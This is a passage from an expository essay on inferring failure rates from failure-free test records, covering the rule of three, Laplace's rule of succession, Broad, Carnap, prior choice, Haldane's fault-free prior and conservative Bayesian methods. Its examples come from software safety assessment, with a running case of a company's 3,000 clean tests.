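| Tests without a failure | Straight-rule estimate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | Failures per million uses at the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
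| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 950,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 259,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 998 |
| 4,603 | 0 | 0.00065 | 0.0010 | 651 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000046 | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000015 | 1 |

Unlike the straight rule's estimate, the bound falls with every clean test, but it never reaches zero. Even three million clean tests do not rule out a failure rate at which the company should expect one failure in its million uses.

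The fourth row comes from a real case. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the software of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. The utility company wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the system would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. It planned to run 5,000 simulated emergencies, although 4,603 without a failure would have been enough. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler shutdown system that did not use software.

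### What 95% confidence means

The calculation gives the probability of the company's record under a supposed failure rate. By itself, it does not show that the system has a 95% probability of failing less than once in 1,000 uses. That conclusion assigns a probability to the failure rate given the record, which requires a prior.

The 95% confidence level describes the method used to compute the bound. Littlewood and Wright explain that 95% of the bounds an assessor might have computed would lie above the true rate. Henderson reports that Hacking distinguishes a procedure that is "usually right" from a conclusion that is "credible on each occasion of use". A procedure can be usually right even when one of its conclusions is probably wrong.

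For example, suppose a developer builds 1,000 systems. Ten of them never fail, and the other 990 fail once in 900 uses on average, which is slightly worse than the bound of one in 1,000. Each system goes through 3,000 tests. All ten good systems pass every test, and so do about 35 of the bad ones. The assessor computes a higher bound for the bad systems that fail a test, and their true failure rate lies below it. The bound is therefore wrong for only about 35 of the 1,000 systems, which is within the 5% error rate that the method allows. But about 35 of the 45 systems with clean records are bad, so a system that passes every test has only a 22% probability of meeting the bound. If most of the developer's systems had been good, that probability would have been above 95%.

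Even specialists sometimes word this loosely. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the software meets its requirement, although Littlewood and Wright had given the correct account in 1997. The slip is easy to make because the two readings can require almost the same evidence. A Bayesian who treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand needs 4,602 demands without a failure for 99% probability, one fewer than a frequentist needs for 99% confidence. With a different prior, the two readings can differ as widely as in the example.

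Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the bound as the true rate. A user of the reactor system wants to know how likely it is to run for, say, a year without failing. The bound does not answer this question, because it does not indicate how high the failure rate might be if it exceeds one in 1,000.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The formula (1 − p)^n is valid only if the cases are independent and all carry the same risk. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that most software violates the second condition. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. When the counter passes its maximum of 65,535, it returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. After 65,535 correct runs, the 95% bound on the failure rate is about one in 22,000, yet the next run is certain to fail.

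The tests must also be a representative sample of later use. In another of Daniels and Tudor's examples, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it works for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the record, not merely a similar one. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The old records contain no such combination, but a new user's data might, and the software would then stop doing its job. They add that the assessor must detect every failure.

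The system also has to stay fixed. Daniels and Tudor hold that a record applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware, and that any change restarts the count unless the developer can show that the change does not matter. If the company retrains its system after the 3,000 tests, it cannot assume the bound holds for the new version.

Repairs after a failed test raise a related problem. Suppose a test requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and after each failure the developer fixes the fault and restarts the count from zero. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system that kept retaking this test would eventually pass even if nobody fixed anything. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1% chance of passing each time, and so a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. They therefore propose that earlier failures should count. Under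 their Bayesian version of the rule, a system that fails on its 1,000th demand must then complete 5,635 further demands without a failure, compared with 4,602 for a system with no earlier failures. They acknowledge that even this rule does not account for the possibility that a repair introduces a new and worse fault.

Daniels and Tudor conclude from such difficulties that many statistical models of software reliability do not deserve confidence. Software does not wear out, and it always fails in the same circumstances. Ladkin and Littlewood accept this, but treat failures as random because nobody knows when the input that causes one will arrive. The general safety standard IEC 61508 accepts the statistical approach, but the aviation standard DO-178C does not. The counter and the leap year show that the assumptions can fail badly, but not that they always do. The reactor system is a favourable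 case because emergencies are far apart and the system restarts after each one, so one demand is unlikely to affect the next.

### Very low failure rates

Even when all the assumptions hold, the rule of three requires many cases without a failure to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many such cases.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a test of one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10 copies at once would take about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. By the rule of three, a 95% bound at that level requires 30 billion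 hours without a failure, about three times the average time to a failure.

Finding and fixing faults, then extrapolating the improvement, can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

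The obstacle is the number of cases, and testers can get through them quickly if each one is quick to run. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement would fall to 1.3 years. They doubt that this helps with real-time systems such as flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. The company can test faster because it can run many requests in parallel, but it would still have to check three million answers to lower its bound to one in a million.

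Road safety poses the same problem, with exposure measured in miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the American rate per mile. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

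Commercial fleets have since accumulated miles much faster than that. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. Even with no deaths, a record of that length would give a 95% bound of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

The record also contains a fatal crash that is hard to classify. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died. The taxi did not cause the crash, but a simple count of deaths in crashes involving driverless cars would include that death. Counting it raises the distance needed for the same bound from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo also changed its software over the course of the record and drove most of the miles in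 a few cities with mild winters, so the miles do not come from a single fixed system on a representative sample of American roads.

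## Laplace's rule of succession

A confidence bound gives an upper limit on a system's failure rate, but not the probability that the next request, or the next million, will succeed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for this, called the rule of succession. If an event has happened in all of n trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 3,000 tests without a failure, it gives a probability of 1 in 3,002 that the company's next request will fail. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, reports that Laplace began publishing on the problem in 1774, apparently without knowing of Bayes's essay.

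### From a uniform prior to the rule

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Laplace introduces his method with an urn that holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. Either both balls are white or only one is. Two white draws are certain in the first case and have a probability of 1/4 in the second. Laplace assumes the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, so their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5. The probability that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10.

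A failure rate can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many hypotheses instead of two. Laplace again treats them all as equally likely, an assumption statisticians call a uniform prior. The rule follows in four steps.

1. If the failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n.
2. Since p is unknown, average this over all values from 0 to 1. The average is the integral of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1).
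3. By the same calculation, the probability of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2).
4. The probability that the next case succeeds, given n successes, is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule puts the probability of success at 1/2 before any tests, 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten. Unlike the straight rule's estimate, this one never reaches 1, and every clean test raises it. A first failure also changes the estimated probability of failure by a smaller proportion. If one test in 3,000 fails rather than none, the straight rule's estimate rises from zero to 1/3,000, while Laplace's doubles from 1/3,002 to 2/3,002.

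### The sunrise

Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He dated the beginning of history to 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, before his time, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day.

Zabell thinks this calculation has perhaps brought Laplace more ridicule than anything else he wrote. Critics often leave out the next sentence, in which Laplace adds that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. The calculation is for a person who knows only the record. Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work in England, called such probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise.

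Other knowledge can also lower the probability of another success. Each red card drawn from an ordinary pack and not put back makes another red card less likely. Zabell reports that the logician John Venn attacked the rule with examples like this. For the company, inspecting the code might justify more confidence than the rule gives, but discovering that all 3,000 tests were in English would justify less.

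Mathematicians also disagreed about whether sunrises resemble draws from an urn. Laplace's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, thought they did, and compared the belief that the sun will rise with the belief that a person will not draw the one black ball among ten million white ones. Joseph Bertrand objected a century later that the chance of drawing the black ball is the same for everybody, while the probability of a sunrise varies from person to person.

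In 1924 the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson showed that the rule can be derived without an urn. Someone need only judge that the cases are exchangeable and that, for any number of cases, every proportion of successes is equally likely beforehand. The resulting probability belongs to the person who makes those judgements, which is consistent with Bertrand's point. A critic of the sunrise figure has to dispute at least one of the two judgements.

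### Longer runs

The same steps give the probability of m further successes. The probability of n + m successes in a row is 1/(n + m + 1), and dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Bayes's table gives the same result without an integral. After n successes, the first ball is the furthest right of n + 1 throws. It stays furthest right through m more throws if the furthest of all n + m + 1 throws was among the first n + 1. Every throw is equally likely to be the furthest, so the probability of this is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

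| Further requests after 3,000 clean tests | Probability that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% |
| 157 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| Unlimited | 0 |

On these assumptions, the company can be 95% confident of only 157 further requests without a failure, about a nineteenth of the number it tested. To be equally confident about a million requests, it would need about 19 million tests without a failure.

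Each of the million requests has a 1 in 3,002 probability of failing, so the company should expect about 333 failures. If it knew that the failure rate was exactly 1 in 3,002, the chance of no failures would be about 10^−145. The actual chance, 0.3%, is far higher because the rate is unknown and might be much lower. The 333 is an average over systems that would fail thousands of times and systems that would hardly fail at all.

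The probability that the next m cases all succeed falls towards zero as m grows. The claim that all cases will succeed cannot be more probable than this for any m, so its probability is zero after any finite record. Zabell calculates that on Laplace's data the sun has only a 56% chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. De Morgan accepted such results and wrote that "no finite experience whatsoever" could make it at all probable that the future will match the past for ever.

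### Broad's bag of counters

The zero arises for an infinite series, but the English philosopher C. D. Broad showed that the difficulty remains when the number of cases is finite. *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (Broad, 1918) imagines a bag of N counters, of which an unknown number are white. Someone draws n counters without putting any back, and all are white. Broad treats the N + 1 possible numbers of white counters, from none to all, as equally likely before the draw.

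The probability that the next counter is white is again (n + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the bag. The probability that every counter in the bag is white is

(n + 1)/(N + 1)

The probability of an all-white bag was 1/(N + 1) before any draws, and such a bag is certain to produce n white draws. The overall probability of n white draws is 1/(n + 1), as in Laplace's calculation. Dividing 1/(N + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives Broad's result. Zabell explains that Broad's result agrees with Laplace's because Laplace's prior makes every number of successes in the first N cases equally likely, which is what Broad assumes about his bag. Zabell also notes that the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had solved the problem in 1799.

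If the company's 3,000 tests and million uses are the counters, N is 1,003,000 and the probability that none is a failure is 3,001/1,003,001, the same 0.3% as before. In a large bag, the probability that all the counters are white is roughly the share already drawn. A person who wants to be 90% sure therefore has to draw about 90% of the counters, and infers the colour of only the remaining 10%.

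Broad thought that real inquiries were worse off than this. Someone who studies the colour of crows may count the same bird twice, sees crows only in certain places and cannot see any future crow. The sample is therefore not what he calls a "fair selection". If only v of the N cases could have entered the sample, and the record has no bearing on the others, the probability of the all-cases claim falls to (n + 1)/(v + 1) × 1/(N − v + 1). If 1,000 of the company's million requests will be in a language the tests left out, the probability of no failure drops from 0.3% to about one in 334,000.

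Since the observed crows are a tiny part of all crows, Broad concluded that the probability of a general law remains "vanishingly small". He thought that no principle of probability could justify people's actual confidence in laws without a further premise about the physical world. For events, he denied that past cases support even a prediction about the next case, because nobody collecting the sample could have observed a future event. An assessor can avoid this result by judging past and future requests exchangeable, as Johnson's version of the rule allows. But that judgement then takes the place of Broad's missing premise, and Hume's question about what justifies it remains unanswered.

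Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys replied to Broad within a year by proposing priors that give some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

### Carnap's engineer

Rudolf Carnap accepted that laws have low probability but denied that this mattered. *On Inductive Logic* (Carnap, 1945) defines a measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. For a law, this measure equals Broad's (n + 1)/(N + 1) in the simplest case and is always zero in an infinite universe, even though scientists often speak of well-confirmed laws.

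According to Carnap, an engineer building a bridge who calls the laws of mechanics very reliable means that this bridge will not be an exception to them. The engineer is not offering to bet that the laws have no exception among billions of billions of cases throughout space and time. Carnap therefore measures the reliability of a law by its instance confirmation, the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that one new case will obey it. Instance confirmation does not depend on how many cases exist, and it approaches 1 as successes accumulate.

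Carnap concludes that "the use of laws is not indispensable for making predictions". He reasons directly from the observed white swans to the next swan. People usually describe this prediction as two steps, from many white swans to the law that all swans are white, and from the law to the next swan. The first step fails if the law has a probability of zero. Carnap still regards the laws in textbooks as efficient tools for finding such predictions.

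This works for single cases, but less well for the larger claims that Carnap also attributes to the engineer, such as that no bridge built by any engineer in the next thousand years will be an exception. By Laplace's formula, a run ten times as long as the record has only about a 9% chance of containing no exception. Carnap suggests that a hundred instances can be judged in the same way as one, which is fair for the company, since its next 100 requests all succeed with probability 96.8%. But the company plans to handle a million requests, and a next-case probability of 99.97% gives little assurance that all of them will succeed.

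### The choice of prior

All these figures depend on the uniform prior. Its traditional defence is the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they know no reason to favour one. John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone who knows no Arabic should therefore give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half.

The principle also gives different answers to the same question, depending on which probability is given a uniform prior. Suppose an assessor considers requests in pairs and assigns a uniform prior to the probability that both requests in a pair succeed. The probability that a single request succeeds is then 2/3 before any tests, and (n + 2)/(n + 3) after n successes. A uniform prior for pairs seems as reasonable as one for single requests, but the two are incompatible. According to Agresti, the statistician R. A. Fisher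 made this general objection in 1956.

A uniform prior on the failure rate is also a strong assumption. It assigns a 90% probability to a rate above one in ten uses and only a 0.1% probability to a rate below one in 1,000, which few people would believe of a system built by competent engineers.

The best-known alternative is the Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives failure rates below one in 1,000 a probability of 2%. A third option, often called the Haldane prior, is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It is improper, meaning that its total is infinite, so it does not define probabilities until enough data arrive. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows that each of the three is flat on some scale. The uniform prior is flat in p itself, the Jeffreys prior in an angle calculated from p, and the Haldane prior in the logarithm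 of the odds, so which prior counts as flat depends on the scale chosen.

Updating the Haldane prior on a record without failures still gives a distribution with an infinite total. But an assessor can use proper priors that come closer and closer to the Haldane prior, and the probability of success in the next case then approaches 1, which is the straight rule's answer. The prior that looks least informative on the scale of odds therefore leads, in the limit, to complete confidence after a single success.

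| Prior | Next request fails | Expected failures in 1,000,000 | No failure in next 3,000 | No failure in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 3,002 | 333 | 50% | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 6,002 | 167 | 71% | 5.5% |
| Haldane (as a limit) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give chances of failure on the next request that differ by a factor of two, and chances of completing the million requests without a failure that differ by a factor of 18. Priors often matter less as data accumulate, and de Finetti showed that people with very different priors come to expect future frequencies close to the observed one. They can still disagree widely about the chance of completing the million requests without a failure, because it depends on how likely the failure rate is to be around one in a million or lower. The 3,000 tests can hardly distinguish such rates from one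 in 100,000, so the assessor's conclusion about rates in that range mostly reflects the prior.

Statisticians have still defended particular priors. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) reports that an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes leads uniquely to the Haldane prior. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen prefer the uniform prior among those meant to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues warn that such priors can lead to conflicting decisions when there are no failures. For example, if the company's old system fails 200 times in a million uses, the company should keep it under the uniform prior but replace it under the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that represents what the assessor actually knows, and think it "better to be candid than conservative". This advice seems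 right, because a deliberately pessimistic prior can lead the company to keep the worse system.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a program will continue to run after t₀ hours of testing without a failure. They describe the assessor's prior for the hourly failure rate by two numbers, a and b. The probability of running for a further t hours without a failure is then

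((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

To represent ignorance, they first consider a prior proportional to one over the failure rate. Like the Haldane prior, it gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. They then use a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, so a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), which gives a program that has run without failure an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. This is the continuous version of the 50% in the company's table. An assessor with this prior would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of a billion more.

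Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor with real prior beliefs. In their examples, the program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the assessor now gives it an even chance of lasting a further million. Before the test began, the assessor must already have given it a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours in one example and a 49.9% chance in another, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior.

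Such a prior needs its own evidence, which might come from the past success of the methods used to build the program. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession here too. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of ten projects, the probability that it does so in the eleventh is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it does not. They consider even this optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones in relevant ways.

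Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about 20 years after they first submitted their original paper. They reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into that paper, because the feasible amount of testing varies between systems and has grown with faster computers. When testers can simulate very large numbers of cases, other doubts matter more, including whether the equipment that checks the results reliably recognises failures.

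## Priors that allow for a system that never fails

Laplace's uniform prior assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, and no test record can raise that probability. The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys thought this was a defect. In papers published between 1919 and 1923, they argued that a law without exceptions should start with some positive probability. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expressed the idea as a formula in 1932, and engineers who assess safety-critical software now use a more cautious version. With these methods, 3,000 clean tests can make the company almost sure that its system will never fail, or barely change its confidence, depending mostly on what it believed before testing.

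### The case for a positive prior

In *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), Wrinch and Jeffreys imagine a whole number about which someone knows nothing, so that every whole number is equally probable. The probability that it is 1,053 is then smaller than any positive fraction. They call this probability an infinitesimal rather than zero, because zero would give a possible proposition the same probability as an impossible one.

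The uniform prior likewise gives a failure rate of exactly zero only an infinitesimal probability, because zero is one of infinitely many possible values. An infinitesimal prior would not help the company, because a finite record can only multiply the odds on a claim by a finite factor, which leaves infinitesimal odds infinitesimal. Wrinch and Jeffreys therefore gave laws an ordinary positive probability that does not shrink as the number of possible cases grows.

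Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, explains why with an example about birds. Suppose he has seen one in 1,000 of the feathered animals in England, and all the ones he saw had beaks. By Broad's formula, the probability that all feathered animals there have beaks is about one in 1,000, which Jeffreys says does not match his own belief "or anybody else's". He blames the uniform prior, which makes it practically certain, before anyone has looked at a bird, that some feathered animals lack beaks, and no feasible amount of evidence can overturn that.

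He proposes instead that "any clearly stated law has a finite prior probability", where "finite" means not infinitesimal. This is possible because the laws that people can write down form a list, and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down the list add up to one. The failure rates between 0 and 1 are too many to list, so they can't all have positive probability.

Jeffreys's appeal to what everybody believes is not very strong, since Hume had already explained such beliefs by habit. Jeffreys's point about learning is better. An assessor who gives a prior of zero to the claim that the system never fails has rejected it before seeing any evidence, and the only reason for doing so is that the uniform prior is convenient.

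### Haldane's formula

Haldane's 1932 paper is better known for the Haldane prior, which has no positive probability at zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) draws attention to a different prior in the same paper. In Haldane's example, a breeder crosses two primulas and counts the seedlings that combine two traits in a new way. If the genes for the traits lie on different chromosomes, the probability of a new combination is exactly one half for each seedling. If they lie on the same chromosome, it can be anything below one half. The plant has 12 pairs of chromosomes, so Haldane gave the value of exactly one half a prior probability of 11/12 and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly between zero and one half. If 160 of 400 seedlings show a new combination, the probability that the value is exactly one half falls from 92% to 2.8%.

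Haldane treated a record without exceptions in the same way. Let t be the prior probability that a system is fault-free, and let the remaining 1 − t be spread evenly over all failure rates. The posterior follows in four steps.

1. A fault-free system is certain to pass n tests.
2. If the system is faulty and all failure rates are equally likely, it passes n tests with probability 1/(n + 1), as in Laplace's calculation.
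3. The overall probability of n clean tests is therefore t + (1 − t)/(n + 1).
4. Dividing t by this figure gives the probability that the system is fault-free, given n clean tests:

t(n + 1)/(tn + 1)

The record multiplies the odds that the system is fault-free by n + 1, which statisticians call the Bayes factor. For the company's 3,000 tests, it is 3,001.

| Prior probability of being fault-free | Posterior after 3,000 clean tests | Next request fails | No failure in 1,000,000 requests |
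|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0% | 1 in 3,002 | 0.3% |
| 0.000001 | 0.3% | 1 in 3,011 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 1 in 94,000 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 1 in 9 million | 99.97% |

When t is 1/2, the posterior probability that every case will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the probability Laplace gave to success in the next case alone. The chance that the next case fails drops to 1/(n + 2)² under Haldane's prior. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) propose this as a replacement for Laplace's rule in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. They also correct a slip in Haldane's general formula, which left a small chance of failure even for someone certain that the system was fault-free.

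Haldane observed that as the record without failures grows, the posterior probability that the system never fails approaches one, "however small be the value of k", where k is his symbol for the prior probability t. But the record has to contain about 1/t cases before the system is as likely as not to be fault-free. If t is one in a million, that takes about a million tests without a failure.

One of Haldane's own examples shows that a record can seem free of exceptions only because nobody has noticed them. He thought there were good but inconclusive reasons to believe that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1, and said that very large samples had contained none. Within weeks of his presenting the paper, the chemist Harold Urey and his colleagues announced the discovery of heavy hydrogen, which has an atomic weight of about 2 and makes up roughly one hydrogen atom in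 6,400.

The factor of 3,001 also depends on what the company assumes about faulty systems. Under the uniform prior, a faulty system fails half the time on average, so passing 3,000 tests almost rules out a fault. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula. If faulty systems fail on average once in α + 1 cases, the factor after n passed tests is n/α + 1. With an average of one failure in 1,001 cases, 3,000 passed tests give a factor of 4, which raises a 50% prior that the system never fails to only 80%. With an average of one failure in 100,001 cases, the factor is 1.03 and the prior rises to 50.7%.

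### Hintikka's laws

Carnap's inductive logic gave universal laws a probability of zero in an infinite universe. Wagenmakers and colleagues attribute this to its condition that the probability of the next case being of a certain kind could depend only on the number of cases so far and how many were of that kind. In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and others let this probability also depend on how many kinds had appeared.

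Suppose each of the company's requests ends in a correct answer, a leaked address or a leaked telephone number. If every answer so far has been correct, Hintikka's approach can give a positive probability to the claim that every answer will be correct. After one leaked address, that probability drops to zero, but the claim that no telephone number will ever leak can still have a positive probability.

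Hintikka started from conditions on predictions instead of a prior over failure rates, but those conditions imply a prior like Haldane's, with separate lumps of probability on the laws. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, gives laws a positive probability by adding to Carnap's logic a rule that corrects the method of prediction as evidence arrives.

These approaches show that a consistent reasoner can become confident of a universal law, but not how confident the reasoner should be at the start. Wagenmakers and colleagues add that the positive probability must go to the one series with no exceptions, because a series can contain exceptions and still have a limiting failure rate of zero.

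### Cromwell's rule

Even with a positive prior, the company cannot become certain through testing that the system never fails. The posterior falls short of one by (1 − t)/(tn + 1), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero unless t was one before testing. With t = 1/2, the shortfall is one in 3,002 after 3,000 tests and about one in a million after a million. A faulty system can pass any finite number of tests, so a clean record can make a fault improbable but cannot rule it out.

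The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to start with a probability of zero or one for a statement unless logic alone can settle it. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it a probability of zero would still not believe it if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

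An assessor with t = 1 likewise has to conclude that a customer's report of a leaked address is mistaken. The uniform prior also breaks Cromwell's rule, because it assigns probability 0 to the system never failing.

The rule excludes only priors of 0 and 1. It allows both a prior of one in a million and a prior of one half, but after 3,000 tests without a failure, these lead to posteriors of 0.3% and 99.97%, respectively.

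### The worst case over everything else

To use Haldane's formula, an assessor has to choose a value for t and decide how likely each failure rate is if the system is faulty. The second choice is harder because it requires a whole distribution. Researchers, mostly at City, University of London, therefore ask assessors to state only the few beliefs they can defend. The researchers then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

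The method goes back to a 2011 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They consider an expert who will state only one belief, for example 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of one in 100,000 and 1% on a system that always fails. The probability that the next demand fails is then about 1%, nearly all of which comes from the expert's 1% doubt.

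Engineers sometimes treat a looser claim as certain once they are fairly confident of a stricter one. Bishop and colleagues noticed such reasoning during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that its main protection software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and the regulators eventually accepted a figure of one in 1,000. Under the worst-case calculation, an expert can safely put the chance of failure on the next demand at one in 1,000 only if their doubt about the stricter claim is below one in 1,000.

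Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply the method to an assessor who states only t, the prior probability that the system is fault-free. They look for the lowest probability, consistent with t, that the system will complete m further uses without failure after passing n tests.

1. Take any distribution of failure rates for a faulty system, and replace it with the single rate q that gives the same chance of passing the n tests.
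2. This cannot raise the predicted chance of future success. When rates vary, the faulty systems that pass the tests are mostly the better ones, which then do better in use than a system with the single rate q.
3. The worst prior therefore has only two possibilities, a rate of zero and a rate of q. The chance of no failure in the next m uses is

(t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^(n+m)) / (t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^n)

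4. The assessor looks for the q that makes this chance smallest. If q is close to zero, a faulty system will hardly ever fail in use. If q is close to one, the tests would have exposed it. The worst value lies in between.

When t is 1/2 and the future is as long as the past, the formula becomes (1 + s²)/(1 + s), where s = (1 − q)^n is the chance that a faulty system passes the tests. Its minimum is 2√2 − 2, or about 83%, which occurs when s is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without a failure. An assessor who gave the system an even chance of being fault-free can be at least about 83% confident of another such year.

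The company plans to use its system far more than it has tested it. With t = 1/2 and 3,000 clean tests, the worst-case chance that the system handles a million requests without failing is 50.6%, about half a percentage point above the company's original 50%. The failure rate that produces this worst case is about 6.5 in a million. A system with that rate passes all 3,000 tests 98% of the time but handles a million requests without failing only 0.15% of the time.

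| Tests without a failure | Worst-case chance of no failure in 1,000,000 requests, prior 0.5 | The same, prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 97.4% | 99.6% |

With a prior probability of 1/2 that the system is fault-free, the company would need about five million clean tests to be 95% confident of a million more requests without a failure. Under Laplace's rule it would need 19 million. A defensible prior for fault-freeness can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, even when the assessor assumes the worst about everything else.

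The worst-case chance also never falls below t, however long the system is in use. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) explain the advantage of this in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*. For an assessor to be 99% confident that a system will survive 100 demands, its failure rate must be about one in 10,000, and for 10,000 demands it must be about one in a million. But an assessor who is 99% confident that the system is fault-free can be 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands.

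### When a pessimistic prior gives an optimistic result

After the company's 3,000 tests, the uniform prior for faulty systems gives a 99.97% chance of a million requests without a failure, while the worst-case prior gives 50.6%. Yet the uniform prior looks more pessimistic before testing, because it implies that a faulty system will fail on half of its requests, whereas the worst-case prior implies only a few failures in a million.

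Strigini and Povyakalo explain that this early pessimism makes the later conclusion optimistic. If an assessor believes that a system is either fault-free or fails nine times in ten, ten successes in a row multiply the odds that it is fault-free by ten billion. The more often the assessor expects a faulty system to fail, the more a run of successes raises their confidence that this one is fault-free. A faulty system is dangerous when it fails rarely enough to pass the tests but still fails in use.

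How much the worst case matters depends on the claim. If the company asks only about the next request, and t is again 1/2, the worst failure rate is about one in 2,300. The chance that the next request fails is then about one in 10,800, so success is still 99.99% probable. If the company asks about a million requests, the worst rate is 6.5 in a million, and the guaranteed probability of no failures falls almost to t, the prior probability that the system never fails. An assessor therefore cannot calculate one "conservative" prior and use it for every question.

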